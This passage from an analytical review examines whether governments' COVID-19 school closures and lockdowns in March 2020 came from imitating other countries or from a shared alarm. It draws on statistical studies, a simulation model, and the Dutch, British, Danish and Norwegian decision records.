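Governments may also have picked up the idea of closing schools through their general ties to the rest of the world. In a worldwide study of school closures, Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues used an index of each country's economic, social and political links abroad, though they did not count neighbours. When time was measured from each country's first case, a country one standard deviation more globalised than another had 1.74 times the daily chance of closing its schools (interval 1.34 to 2.24). They suggest that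 well-connected governments heard sooner about what others were doing and were more open to influence from international organisations, including the WHO.

The WHO is an unlikely source for this policy, though, because its report on China had suggested only that countries with imported cases consider closing schools, and that they run simulations first. Well-connected countries also receive more travellers, and their governments may have expected the virus to spread faster than the official counts showed. Italy was the most obvious model in early March, but countries that imported more from Italy closed their schools only slightly sooner, and only in some versions of the analysis, with a hazard ratio that rounds to 1.00.

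### Stay-at-home orders in Africa

The main exception is *Prioritizing public health* (Murray and Rutland, 2022), which covers stay-at-home orders in all 54 African countries from 31 January to 7 June 2020. Forty-one countries issued an order and 13 never did. For each day, Murray and Rutland calculated the share of a country's bordering states that already had an order in force.

Taken alone, this share had a weak positive association with a country's own decision, but that disappeared once other factors were included. In eight of the nine versions of the full analysis, the effect of bordering states was indistinguishable from zero, and in the ninth it was weakly negative.

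Conditions at home mattered more than neighbours' moves. On an average day, a country without an order had about a 1% chance of issuing one. The first few cases, relative to the number of doctors, added 1.4 percentage points to that chance. Recent experience of Ebola added 1.9 points, and each step down a five-level scale of preparedness added almost one point. These effects are large next to the 1% average, as one would expect if governments were worried about their own hospitals.

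Murray and Rutland found that the orders came in an S-shaped wave, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They suggest that governments were learning from one another or yielding to growing pressure to conform. But they calculated their variable for the wave from the calendar alone, with its peak fixed at the middle of the study period, so it has the same value for every country on a given day. Frightening news from Europe could have produced the same wave in countries that ignored one another.

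Set side by side, the four studies that report on countries' own characteristics agree about some of these and conflict on others:

| Study | Earlier adopters nearby | The country's own outbreak | More democracy | Better preparation or more hospital beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebhatu and colleagues: five measures, OECD | Faster | No clear effect of deaths | Slower | Slower |
| Lundgren and colleagues: emergencies, worldwide | More likely | No clear effect of deaths | Most likely in weak democracies | No clear effect |
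| Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues: school closures, worldwide | Not tested | Not tested | No clear effect | Slower |
| Murray and Rutland: stay-at-home orders, Africa | No clear effect | More likely once cases appeared | Less likely on one of two measures | Less likely |

The studies come closest to agreeing on preparation. Lundgren and colleagues also found that better-prepared states were less likely to declare an emergency, although the difference was not statistically significant. Governments with more beds, or with working systems for finding and isolating cases, had alternatives to closing everything and could wait longer. This is hard to explain if all governments were blindly copying each other, and it suggests that domestic needs shaped the timing even where neighbours also influenced it.

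The disagreement about neighbours may come partly from how the researchers handled time. Murray and Rutland's S-shaped curve accounts for any continent-wide surge, so bordering states can explain only what remains. The OECD study measures time from each country's first case, so a surge on particular calendar dates can show up in the neighbour counts. With a similar calendar curve, the OECD estimate of 1.32 might well have been lower. But Lundgren and colleagues also allowed for a trend over time, and they still found a regional effect.

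Shared borders are also a narrow measure of influence in Africa. Six of the 54 countries are islands with no land borders, and Senegal's government might pay more attention to France than to Guinea-Bissau. The studies also covered different policies. A stay-at-home order is especially harsh where many people earn their food day by day, so African governments had more reason to consider their own circumstances before copying one than rich countries had before cancelling concerts.

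The effects in Africa may also be weak because less democratic governments respond less to their neighbours. In the OECD model that lets the neighbour effect vary with democracy, neighbours have almost no influence on a country with a democracy score of 60. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classed most African countries as partly free or not free. This explanation is a guess, because it applies a pattern from a few unusual OECD members to a continent that the study did not cover.

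### A simulated world of copying governments

Statistical studies look for signs of influence in real decisions. Oswald, Suchak and Malleson (2023), in *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion*, instead simulated a world in which governments copy one another and compared it with what happened in March 2020. An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many separate actors, each following simple rules. Here the actors are 164 countries, each of which either has or has not adopted a lockdown. The researchers used full school closure as a stand-in for lockdown, so their results are about school closures. The simulated governments take no account of cases or deaths.

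In the model, each government looks for countries similar to its own. The distance between two countries is the average of their gaps in income per head, democracy and location, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Two equally rich and equally democratic countries on opposite sides of the globe are (0 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.33 apart. Two adjacent countries that are equally democratic but differ in income by a quarter of the full range are about 0.08 apart.

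A government closes its schools when its average distance from the 18 most similar countries that have already closed theirs falls below a threshold. The threshold averages about 0.13 and is higher for democracies, so they follow more readily, in line with the OECD study. Each government also has a roughly 1% chance each day of closing schools on its own initiative, and this chance is higher in densely populated and less democratic countries.

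The simulation closely reproduced the worldwide wave of closures: its average count had a correlation above 0.99 with the real count, and the two never differed by much more than 10% of all countries. This shows that copying among similar countries could have produced a wave of the right shape, but it is weak evidence that copying did, because Oswald and colleagues built imitation into the rules and then adjusted the settings until the curve fitted. They did not test whether a model of governments reacting separately to the same news would have fitted as well.

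The model did much worse at predicting which countries would close their schools by a given date. In mid-March it had the right status for only about half of them. Roughly half of all countries had closed their schools by then, so random guessing would have done about as well. Oswald and colleagues then corrected the simulation every few days with real data, discarding the runs that fitted badly and continuing from those that fitted well. This cut the error in the worldwide total by about 30% but barely improved the predictions for individual countries.

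In some runs, the wave was far behind the real one by 20 March because not enough governments had acted on their own at the start, so the rest had too few similar countries to follow.

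## Whether a shared alarm explains the pattern instead

Governments that acted in the same fortnight may have been reacting to the same news. Ministers everywhere saw the pictures from Lombardy's hospitals and heard the WHO declare a pandemic, whether or not they were watching what other governments did.

This common shock is hard to separate from imitation because both produce nearly the same pattern of lockdown dates. Economists call this the reflection problem, after a 1993 paper by Charles Manski. A person and their mirror image move together, and someone who sees only the movement cannot tell which causes the other. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) followed 602 state laws over seven decades, and they cite Manski when they warn that most of their findings do not establish causes.

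### Six countries that never observe one another

Imagine six countries, A to F, whose governments know nothing of what the others do. For ten days none of them acts. On the evening of the tenth day a health agency announces that a dangerous disease is spreading, and all six governments decide to close their schools. The paperwork takes one day in A, two days in B and C, three days in D and E, and four days in F. A researcher who had only the dates would see this:

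| Day | Countries already closed | Countries still open that morning | Closures that day | Share closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 11 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 12 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 13 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 14 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

On eleven days, all six countries started the day with their schools open. That gave the governments 66 chances to close schools, and they took one (1.5%). On the three days that started with schools closed in at least one country, the remaining governments had nine chances and took five (56%). A government therefore looks about 37 times as likely to close its schools once another has done so, even though none was watching the others.

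A Cox model can reproduce this illusion if it compares countries the same number of days after their first case, as Sebhatu and colleagues did. Suppose A found its first case on day 2 and F on day 8. Six days after A's first case, on day 8, no country had acted, and A's schools stayed open. Six days after F's first case, on day 14, five countries had acted, and F closed its schools. A researcher would credit F's closure to those five countries, when the real difference is that the announcement had been made by day 14 but not by day 8.

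Comparing countries on the same calendar day removes the false appearance of imitation that a shared alarm creates, because every government that has yet to act then faces the same number of earlier adopters. It also hides any real worldwide imitation, because governments that follow the rest of the world and governments that follow the news become more likely to act on the same days. Dates can reveal influence only if, on a given day, some governments had more peers that had already locked down than others did.

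### How far the objection weakens the OECD result

Sebhatu and colleagues' main defence is that regional counts predicted adoption better than a count across the whole OECD. If one alarm had reached every government equally, the regional counts should have predicted adoption no better than the OECD-wide count.

But they give no figures for this comparison. If the OECD-wide count was weaker only in its hazard ratio for each earlier adopter, a single shared alarm could produce the gap simply because the OECD-wide count rises by more. Suppose an alarm makes every government ten times as likely to act on a given day, while the OECD-wide count rises from 0 to 30 and the count in a region of six countries rises from 0 to 5. The hazard ratio for each earlier adopter would then be 1.08 for the OECD-wide count (1.08³⁰ ≈ 10) and 1.58 for the regional count.

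Alarms can also be regional. Suppose instead that A, B and C hear the announcement on the evening of day 10 and close their schools on days 11, 12 and 13, while D, E and F hear it ten days later and close theirs on days 21, 22 and 23. A country is now about 32 times as likely to close its schools on a given day if another country in its group has already done so (4 closures in 6 chances, against 2 in 96). It is about 9 times as likely to close them if any country has already done so (5 in 36, against 1 in 66). The regional count predicts closures far better than the overall count, even though no country is imitating another.

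Different regions had reason for alarm at different times in 2020. South Korea was fighting a large outbreak about two weeks before Chile found its first case. But most OECD members are European, and the study splits Europe into four regions whose governments all saw the news from Italy at the same time. Regional alarms would not easily explain why governments in one part of Europe acted before those in another.

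The researchers' main results held when they added an indicator for the WHO's declaration, which also counts in their favour. But the indicator rose so closely with the neighbour counts that the data held little information about how to divide the effect between them. It also captures only one step in an alarm that grew for more than three weeks, from the outbreak in Lombardy to the simulations that Imperial College London published on 16 March, which political leaders cited widely.

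The controls for each country's own epidemic are also weak. Deaths lag infections, and confirmed cases undercounted them. The researchers acknowledge the undercount but argue that officials had no other figures when they made decisions. Officials could still guess at hidden infections, however, and because travellers carry the virus across borders, those guesses would have risen together in neighbouring countries.

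The weak link between local deaths and closures is not a sign of imitation either. Sebhatu and colleagues call a uniform threat "at best, a partial answer", because neighbours' actions predicted a country's timing better than most measures of its own needs did. But a government that closed its schools as a precaution, as they suggest many did, would have had few deaths at home whether or not other countries had influenced it.

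The estimated hazard ratio of 1.32 for each earlier adopter in the region therefore combines influence and shared alarm in unknown proportions. It could also miss some influence, because Italy is grouped in a different region from France and Austria and so doesn't count as an earlier adopter for either.

### What the WHO's declarations changed

*Diffusion by Leadership* includes the alarm in its statistical analysis. Shen and Vega ran a separate Cox model for each of five measures. By their reading, the WHO had recommended three of them (closing schools, closing workplaces and cancelling public events) and advised against the other two (restricting domestic travel and banning international travel). If governments trusted the WHO's expertise, its pandemic declaration of 11 March should have sped up the three recommended measures and slowed the travel restrictions. If the declaration only frightened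 everyone, it should have sped up all five.

Their variable for the declaration equals 1 on the five days from 11 to 15 March and 0 otherwise. The models also include the number of countries that had already adopted the measure, worldwide and in the same region, along with worldwide cases and deaths. Further variables mark the five days after the United States or China adopted the measure. Others describe each country, including its own cases, air traffic, health system and government ideology.

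Governments were significantly more likely to adopt each of the three recommended measures during the five-day window. Forty-six countries cancelled public events in those days, and all three measures gained more adopters than in the previous ten weeks. The declaration's estimated effect on both travel measures was indistinguishable from zero, although the researchers had expected it to slow their adoption.

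The number of countries worldwide that had already adopted a measure also predicted whether a government would adopt it, for all five measures. The number in the government's own region predicted school closures and both kinds of travel restriction, where each adopter in the region had about twice the effect of an adopter anywhere in the world. The regional number made no clear difference to workplace closures or cancelled events.

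Including both the regional and worldwide counts in one model improves on the OECD study. If a single worldwide alarm had driven all the policies, the regional count should have explained nothing beyond what the worldwide count did. This was the case for workplaces and public events, so a shared alarm could explain those results without imitation. The regional count did explain more for schools and travel, so either neighbours influenced each other or the alarm differed by region.

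International travel bans are the strongest evidence for imitation. The WHO had advised against restricting travellers since 10 January, and on 29 February it pointed out that several countries that had refused entry to travellers were reporting cases anyway. Saam and colleagues note that national pandemic plans did not provide for closing borders either. Governments closed them regardless, and the effects of other countries' earlier adoptions were among the largest in the study. Shen and Vega think ministers copied a measure they already trusted.

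They also offer explanations that involve no copying. Governments have long shut out travellers during epidemics. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people who expect heavy losses will gamble to avoid them. A minister who expects such losses may therefore prefer a doubtful measure to none. Ministers may also have restricted travel to reassure voters, without expecting it to stop the virus.

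The evidence that some kind of alarm moved governments in mid-March is stronger than the evidence that the declaration itself did. The five-day window opens two days after Italy's national lockdown and also includes the American declaration of a national emergency on 13 March and the Spanish lockdown of 14 March. The travel measures provide a partial check, because a general alarm should have sped them up too. But governments tended to restrict foreign travel first, and many had banned foreign travellers before 11 March, whereas restrictions on movement at home grew steadily afterwards. A government that had already closed its border may have seen closing schools and cancelling public events as the obvious next step, whatever the WHO recommended. Governments that closed every school before finding a case also went well beyond the WHO's cautious advice.

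Another weakness is that each country's clock starts when its region reaches ten cases. On any given day, all countries in a region therefore have the same clock time and the same values for the declaration, worldwide deaths and both counts of earlier adopters. The model can separate the effects of these variables only by comparing regions that reached ten cases on different dates. Although the study covers most of the world's countries, it has only as many independent comparisons for these variables as it has regions.

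Shen and Vega used a second method, which averages many decision trees, to rank the predictors of school closures. It also placed the declaration near the top, alongside the two counts of earlier adopters. They report that three more measures, including stay-at-home requirements, fit their account. They argue only that the WHO sped up three policies, not that it was the main cause of the wave. This is plausible, since the WHO was widely trusted. In a survey they cite, 83% of political and other elites rated it positively.

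The legal emergency of 30 January prompted few governments to act, although it was the stronger measure in law because a binding treaty required the Director-General to issue recommendations. Shen and Vega conclude that a clear political message can achieve more than a formal mechanism. A simpler explanation is that the news had become much worse by March. In their models, adoption sped up as deaths rose around the world. The comparison does show that legal force alone did not produce closures, but it reveals little about how persuasive the WHO was, because in January the WHO had not yet named any closures for governments to adopt.

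The WHO has gained no power of enforcement since, so in another pandemic it would again depend on governments choosing to follow its advice. In May 2025 its member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preparing for and responding to pandemics. They had discussed ways to compel compliance in early talks, but the agreement contains none. Under Article 19, the countries that join are to set up a mechanism for putting the treaty into practice, but it must be "facilitative in nature" and may make only non-binding recommendations.

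### Fifty governors and one alarm

The American states provide a useful test because their governors all faced the same national alarm and the federal government left most closures to them. In *Pandemic Politics*, Adolph, Amano and colleagues (2020) studied when the 50 states announced limits on gatherings, school closures, restaurant restrictions, closures of non-essential businesses and stay-at-home orders. They measured time for every state from 26 February, when the virus was first reported to be spreading within the country. Their model therefore compares states on the same date, so any alarm that affected them all equally does not change the comparison.

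A weak link between neighbours remained. A state where no neighbour had adopted a measure was 26% less likely to announce it on a given day than one where half had. The result was significant only at the 10% level, with a 90% interval from 0.4% to 45%. For a state with four neighbours, two earlier adopters would therefore multiply the daily chance of acting by about 1.36. For an OECD country, two earlier adopters in its region would multiply it by about 1.74 (1.32²). States differ from countries in many ways, but one would expect a smaller effect after removing a shared alarm.

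The states nevertheless acted at almost the same time. None had taken any of the five measures before 10 March. By 23 March, 44 had discouraged or restricted gatherings and 48 governors had told or advised schools to close. The states acted at least as close together as the OECD countries did, even though neighbours had little detectable influence. A shared alarm can evidently produce a wave of closures without governments copying their neighbours. Governors may still have copied the country as a whole, which a comparison of states on the same day cannot detect.

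Other studies of the states also found little sign of influence between neighbours. In *Following the Science?*, Murray and Murray (2022) examined stay-at-home orders from 1 March to 10 April, when 42 governors issued one. A one-standard-deviation increase in orders among bordering states raised the daily chance of an order by 0.7 percentage points, just short of statistical significance. The effect disappeared when they grouped states by eight economic regions instead of by shared borders.

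Murray and Murray still conclude that other governors' timing mattered most, because the strongest predictor in their model was an S-shaped curve of orders over time. A typical change in this variable moved the daily chance of an order by 3.3 percentage points, about eight times as much as a typical change in deaths per intensive-care bed. More than half of the orders came in the six days from 23 to 28 March. But as with the S-shaped curve in the African study, shared news could have produced this wave as easily as imitation.

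Elhadad and Sommer (2022), in *Policy diffusion in federal systems during a state of emergency*, counted the days each of the 42 US states that locked down took to do so after 16 March, when President Trump announced a national plan to slow the virus. They found no association between this delay and how fast neighbouring states had acted or how strict those states' orders were. But with twelve variables and only 42 states, their analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also left out the eight states that never locked down, which most clearly resisted any pressure to conform.

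Cui, Heal and colleagues, in *The Political Economy of Responses to COVID-19 in the USA*, reached the opposite conclusion. They built a game-theory model, in which each state's best choice depends on what the others choose, and tested it on stay-at-home and mask orders. They found that states strongly influenced one another, and that if enough states adopt such a policy, they can lead the rest to follow.

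The disagreement may arise because states followed political allies more than neighbours. DellaVigna and Kim cite Cui and colleagues as evidence that COVID-19 policies spread along party lines. In their own data, the best predictor of a state adopting a law between the 1950s and the 1990s was adoption by nearby states. Since 2000, the best predictor has been adoption by states under the same party's control. State laws on COVID-19 followed this partisan pattern, while vaccination laws since 1980 had not.

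Party also made a large difference to timing. Adolph and colleagues found that Republican governors were about half as likely as Democratic governors to announce a given measure on a given day, and took two days longer on average. The gap persisted when they controlled for deaths in the state, Trump's share of the vote and the policies of the states it usually copies. By comparison, a state with four confirmed cases was just 14% less likely to act on a given day than one with 426. Two studies of stay-at-home orders, Murray and Murray's and *The Politics of Pandemics*, also found that Democratic governors were more likely to issue them. Elhadad and Sommer agree that Democrats were faster, but found that, contrary to their hypothesis, states that approved of Trump were faster too.

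The party gap complicates the shared-alarm explanation, because the same news can frighten some people more than others. Republican voters were less worried about the virus, and Trump compared it to flu on 4 March. A Republican governor who waited may have been copying other Republicans or responding to voters who were not yet alarmed. The same doubt applies to international studies. Mistur and colleagues found that countries followed their political peers, but similar governments may react alike to the same news without copying each other. In Shen and Vega's models, members of China's Belt and Road Initiative, an infrastructure programme, were slower to adopt all five measures, perhaps because they did not want to damage relations with Beijing.

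### Designs that could separate imitation from alarm

The simplest remedy is to compare governments on the same date, as Adolph and colleagues did. Researchers comparing countries have tried a partial remedy, controlling for a general trend over time, with mixed results. Sebhatu and colleagues made their data and code public, so others could rerun the OECD analysis with time measured by calendar date for every country. The regional counts would still vary between countries on the same day, so a hazard ratio that stayed near 1.32 would be much harder to attribute to a worldwide alarm. No one appears to have published such a test.

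A researcher could also test whether false neighbours predict closures as well as real ones. DellaVigna and Kim similarly compare how closely the first ten states to adopt a law cluster on the map with how closely they would cluster if adoption were random. For March 2020, a researcher could assign countries to invented regions thousands of times and recalculate the effect of earlier adopters each time. If the invented regions predicted closures as well as the real ones, the apparent neighbour effect would only reflect countries closing at about the same time. This test could rule out a worldwide alarm as the whole explanation, but not regional alarms.

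To rule out both, researchers need something that changed one government's policy by chance and had no other effect on its neighbours. Close elections come close to meeting this requirement. In late 2019 Kentucky's Republican governor narrowly lost to a Democrat, Andy Beshear, while Republicans easily won every other statewide race. Because the election could easily have gone the other way, the state's early restrictions were partly a matter of chance. Courtemanche, Garuccio and colleagues (2021) used the election to study the impact of those restrictions in *Chance elections, social distancing restrictions, and KENTUCKY's early COVID-19 experience*. Researchers could also use it to test whether Kentucky's decisions influenced the states around it.

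Beshear closed Kentucky's bars and restaurants on 16 March, ten days after the state's first case. Neighbouring Tennessee had found its first case a day before Kentucky, but its Republican governor waited until 22 March to do the same. A single pair of states proves little, and even a study of every close election might detect no effect. Adolph and colleagues estimate that replacing a Republican governor with a Democrat brings a measure forward by about two days, and that a state acts less than one day later when none of its neighbours have acted than when half have. If a single neighbour acted two days earlier, a state would probably act only hours sooner.

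DellaVigna and Kim come closer to a causal test by studying what happens when one party takes full control of a state government that the two parties had shared. Since 1990, such a change has made the state about two percentage points more likely each year to adopt a given law favoured by the new majority, compared with laws that lean the other way. Laws without a partisan slant became no more likely. They found no partisan effect for the years 1950 to 1989. This is good evidence that party control changes policy, but it does not show that states influence each other's decisions.

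Nobody seems to have found a chance event that would distinguish imitation from shared alarm in the international wave of March 2020. Such an event, perhaps a school holiday fixed years in advance, would have to delay or hasten one country's decision for reasons unrelated to the virus, and by enough to have a detectable effect on its neighbours' dates. Most governments acted within a fortnight, so few events could have made that much difference. Records of what ministers and their advisers discussed before they acted may therefore be more informative than further analysis of the dates.

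## How other countries' decisions moved leaders and advisers

Ministers' and advisers' meeting notes and written advice, along with later interviews and inquiry testimony from some of them, point to three ways in which one government's decision affected another. Italy's lockdown changed British advisers' view of what a democracy could do. In the Netherlands, teachers, parents and opposition politicians compared their government unfavourably with others. Leaders may also have hoped that voters would reward them for following other countries, although the evidence for this is weak.

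How trustworthy such evidence is depends partly on when it was produced. People who explain a decision months later know how it turned out and may have a reputation to defend. Explanations given on the day can also be self-serving, because a minister announcing a drastic measure wants it to look unavoidable. Notes officials wrote for colleagues before the decision are usually more reliable.

### What Italy showed British advisers

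Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, led the team behind the simulations of 16 March. He also sat on SAGE, the group of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies. In December 2020 he told The Times that he and his colleagues had thought of lockdown as something for a one-party state, and had assumed that no European government could get away with it. He said, "And then Italy did it. And we realized we could."

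The National Pulse, a partisan American website, quoted more of the interview in an article attacking lockdowns. According to these extracts, Ferguson first suspected a Chinese cover-up, but China's data later persuaded him that lockdowns worked. He therefore took China's falling case counts as evidence that a lockdown could control the virus, and Italy's decree as evidence that a European government could impose one. This was learning rather than emulation, since he would presumably have drawn the opposite conclusion if Italians had ignored the decree.

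Italy's example did not change British advice at once. The minutes of SAGE's meeting on 13 March, four days after the Italian decree, record a unanimous view that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. Three days later, Ferguson's team recommended suppression. They wrote that they had reached this conclusion only in the previous few days, partly because they had doubled their estimate of how many patients would need intensive care after seeing Italian and British data. They also warned that nobody knew how people would respond to such disruptive measures over a long period.

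Ferguson's team stressed hospital figures in March, while in December he stressed what was politically possible. The two accounts are compatible, since an adviser has to believe a measure is both necessary and feasible. But the March paper is better evidence of what was decisive, because the team wrote it at the time and had to give reasons that other scientists could check. By December lockdowns were familiar across Europe, which made it easy to remember the Italian decree as the turning point. Ferguson had also become a favourite target for opponents of lockdown, so he may have had a reason to emphasise that other countries went first.

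The politicians who made the decisions were slower to learn from Italy. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in November 2025 that the country's four governments had done "too little, too late", and called February 2020 a lost month. It also criticised the idea that people would soon tire of restrictions, which it said had no basis in behavioural science. Some people in government evidently still doubted that the British would comply, despite Italy's example.

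Boris Johnson, the prime minister in 2020, told the inquiry that reports from Italy's hospitals had rattled him. He was reacting to the disease rather than imitating the Italian government. Britain locked down two weeks after Italy.

### How the Dutch came to close their schools

Dutch officials recorded the pressure to conform before their government yielded to it. On 11 March 2020 the Dutch health minister, Bruno Bruins, joined a video call with colleagues from nine other European countries, including Italy, France, Germany, Denmark and the United Kingdom. According to a summary Dutch officials wrote that day, several ministers complained that young people were not following the rules, and those whose countries were closing schools hoped the closures would make the public take the virus more seriously.

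Germany and the United Kingdom said they found it hard not to close schools when all their neighbours were doing so, although they saw no scientific evidence for closures at that stage. Bruins said the Netherlands did not want to close its schools.

The note is unusually direct evidence of pressure to emulate, because the ministers were speaking privately, before they had decided, and named other governments' choices as a reason to adopt a policy that they did not think the evidence supported. However, it is only a short summary by officials from a third country. "All their neighbours" was an exaggeration in Britain's case, since Ireland and France announced their national closures only the next day. Most German states announced closures on 13 March, and Britain did so on 18 March. By then both countries had many more cases, so the pressure that the ministers described may not have decided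 the matter.

The WHO declared a pandemic on the same day, but this made less impression. The Dutch health ministry noted that the declaration did not change Dutch policy.

On 12 March the Outbreak Management Team (OMT), the panel of medical experts that advises the government during epidemics, recommended cancelling events with more than 100 people but keeping schools open. It argued that closing schools would do little to slow the virus as long as sick children stayed at home, and would keep parents away from essential jobs, including jobs in health care. The cabinet accepted this advice. The municipal health services agreed, and thought the risk of children spreading the virus at school was very small.

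Prime Minister Mark Rutte had to defend the decision in parliament that evening. Members pointed out that many countries had closed all their schools and asked why the Netherlands had not. One said other countries were bewildered by the Dutch government's carefree attitude, and another did not want the Netherlands to join the countries that had acted too late. Rutte replied that there were few infections in schools, and that closing them would keep nurses, police officers and firefighters at home.

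In late February, before the Netherlands had a confirmed case, the government's crisis committee had already seen a survey response in which someone asked, "Other countries are taking measures, why aren't we?" By 12 March the government's communications staff were reporting that people repeatedly contrasted the strict measures abroad with the Dutch advice not to shake hands. They also reported that people were asking whether the Netherlands would end up like Italy, and that parents were calling for schools to close.

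On 12 March Belgium announced that it would suspend lessons, and the two German states that border the Netherlands announced closures the next day. On 14 March the Dutch government still stated on its website that closing every school would not benefit public health. Officials talked with school representatives on Friday 13 March and again on Sunday 15 March, according to a government answer published by the lower house of the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2020). That Sunday the cabinet decided to close schools and nurseries from the next day, although the Outbreak Management Team (OMT) had not recommended it.

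### Neighbours, teachers and parents

The cabinet told parliament that more and more schools were unable to stay open. Some teachers and children were ill, others were staying home as a precaution, and parents and school staff were worried. The cabinet said this called for a clear decision. Schools would still look after the children of essential workers, which answered the strongest objection Rutte had raised three days earlier.

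This explanation is plausible, because a government can order schools to stay open but cannot run them without teachers, and the ministers spoke to the schools' representatives on the day they decided. But the outbreak was also getting worse, with five deaths by 12 March and 24 by the middle of the month. Some Dutch experts were publicly disputing the official view of children, arguing that they could spread the virus even if they rarely became very ill. Teachers and parents could have lost confidence for these reasons even if Belgian and German schools had stayed open.

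However, teachers and parents could also see what was happening across the border. A Dutch parent who heard that children in Antwerp and Cologne were staying home had a new reason to doubt that Dutch classrooms were safe. Foreign closures may therefore have added to the domestic pressure the cabinet described, though no survey seems to have measured by how much.

The cabinet's silence about its neighbours does not prove that ministers ignored them. The government said the new measures followed the advice of the national public health institute, although the OMT, which that institute convenes, had not recommended closing schools. Ministers who cited expert advice for a decision their experts had not supported would probably not have admitted it if they were copying Belgium.

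The Dutch Safety Board's *Approach to COVID-19 crisis* (2022) does not estimate how much other countries' closures influenced the Dutch government. The board, an independent body that investigates disasters, examined how the government made its decisions up to September 2020, but did not study the international aspects of the response. It found that the OMT's chair had an advisory role in practically all the crisis teams, and that the focus on controlling the infection left too little room for other interests. The school closure was an exception to the OMT's influence.

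The Dutch government refused to copy its neighbours' full lockdowns in March 2020. After 15 March, supporters of a full lockdown pointed to Belgium and France, which had both imposed one, and members of parliament asked why the Netherlands had not. On 17 March officials warned in a briefing that differences from nearby countries could make the Dutch measures look bad and increase the pressure to adopt similar ones. The cabinet rejected a full lockdown because of the harm it would do to society. Officials compared the situation with that in Italy, where hospitals were already overwhelmed, and concluded that the Netherlands still had a choice.

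On 23 March the Dutch government banned most gatherings until June, closed hairdressers and introduced fines. Prime Minister Mark Rutte called this an "intelligent lockdown", but people could still leave home freely, so it was not a lockdown in the sense used here.

The cabinet faced pressure from other countries' example in both cases, but gave way only on schools. Schools were already closing on their own, whereas nothing comparable forced the government to order people indoors. A full lockdown would also have been much more costly. This suggests that the trouble in the schools was decisive and that the neighbours' closures mainly added to it. Without the closures abroad, the Dutch might have kept their schools open longer, but probably not much longer.

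The same pressure appeared on the island of Ireland, where two governments share an open border. The Irish government closed its schools on 12 March. In Northern Ireland, First Minister Arlene Foster and Deputy First Minister Michelle O'Neill at first agreed that it was too early to do the same. O'Neill, whose party wants a united Ireland, changed her position the next day and called for immediate closure. Ireland's decision had split Northern Ireland's government, but schools there stayed open until the following week, when the rest of the United Kingdom closed them too.

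In both places, politicians used a neighbour's decision to press their own government, which fits the OECD finding that democracies followed their neighbours more closely.

### Whether voters rewarded governments for following

A leader might also copy a lockdown because it looks popular. One survey can test part of this idea because Italy announced its national lockdown on 9 March, while interviews were under way in France, Germany, Poland and Spain. *Crisis signaling* (De Vries, Bakker and colleagues, 2021) compares people who answered before the announcement with people who answered afterwards. If interview dates were effectively random, any difference between the two groups should reflect what happened in between.

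In the online survey, which ran from 5 to 25 March, 5,303 respondents said which party, if any, they felt close to. After Italy's lockdown, the share who felt close to a governing party was 4.4 percentage points higher, allowing for differences in age, education and other characteristics. The standard error of 1.9 points implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 8.1 points, so the gain could have been very small or quite large. Support for the prime minister's party (in France, the president's) was 4.5 points higher. Neither support for far-right parties nor where respondents placed themselves between left and right changed significantly.

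De Vries and colleagues think that Italy's lockdown acted as a signal of danger, and that anxious people in other countries rallied around their governments, as people often do at the start of a war. Google searches for "lockdown" jumped in all four countries when Italy announced its lockdown, so the news clearly reached the public. Searches for "intensive care unit" showed no such pattern, which counts against the idea that voters were checking how well prepared their own hospitals were. The effect also did not vary consistently with education, as it might have if it depended on careful reasoning about the government's competence.

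The comparison has weaknesses. Only 488 people answered after the lockdown, an average of 122 per country, against 4,815 before. The later respondents were older and less educated, and although the researchers adjusted for this, the two groups may have differed in ways the survey did not record. Feeling close to a party also differs from approving of the government or intending to vote for it. Party closeness usually changes slowly, which makes a jump within days more surprising.

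The growing epidemic may also have produced some of the gain before Italy locked down. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the lockdown had happened on 5, 6 or 7 March, they found that support for the leader's party was already rising, though support for the governing parties as a group had not changed significantly. The later interviews took place after other alarming events, including the WHO's pandemic declaration.

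The researchers repeated the analysis without anyone interviewed after their own country had locked down, and the results barely changed. But this does not rule out an effect from milder domestic measures. On 12 March, five days before the French lockdown began, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would close all its schools. Some of the French respondents who remained in the analysis could have been reacting to that announcement.

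If the estimate is right, the governments gained support before they had locked down, so it does not show that voters rewarded them for copying Italy. If anything, this should have made leaders less afraid of waiting. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that voters across Europe were turning against governments that lagged behind Italy, though people can demand stricter measures and still support the government that has to introduce them.

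De Vries and colleagues also cite research by Blais and colleagues, who found that lockdowns raised people's intention to vote for the party of their own prime minister or president. A leader who knew this would have had an incentive to lock down. But that incentive would exist even if no other country had locked down, and the evidence appeared only after most European leaders had made their decisions. To show that the hope of popularity led governments to follow one another, researchers would need proof that leaders expected to gain support and acted on that expectation.

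### Who decided in Denmark and Norway

Denmark announced national closures unusually early. On the evening of 11 March, its prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said that schools and nurseries would close and that public employees without essential duties would go home. Germany, Norway and Sweden had not yet announced national closures, so Denmark was not following its closest neighbours. Its own outbreak had become visible, with confirmed cases rising from 35 to 514 in two days.

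The Danish parliament later appointed a group of experts, led by the political scientist Jørgen Grønnegaard Christensen, to examine the decision. In January 2021 they reported that the prime minister's office had taken control of the response, and that the Danish Health Authority had not recommended closures on this scale. Frederiksen had told the public that the authorities recommended them. Her government, like the Dutch cabinet four days later, cited expert support for a measure that went beyond what its main medical advisers had proposed. The public explanations in both countries are a poor guide to why the politicians acted.

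Norway announced similar closures the day after Denmark, too soon to have learned from the results of Denmark's. Imitation is plausible, since the two countries are close in culture, language and institutions. But Norway's outbreak was also growing quickly, and Norwegian officials had been watching Italy for more than two weeks.

A commission appointed by Norway's government and led by the doctor Stener Kvinnsland reported in April 2021. It found that the Directorate of Health, a government agency, had formally made the decision to lock down, although the constitution required the government itself to make such an important decision. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health, which provides scientific advice on epidemics, had not recommended closing all the schools.

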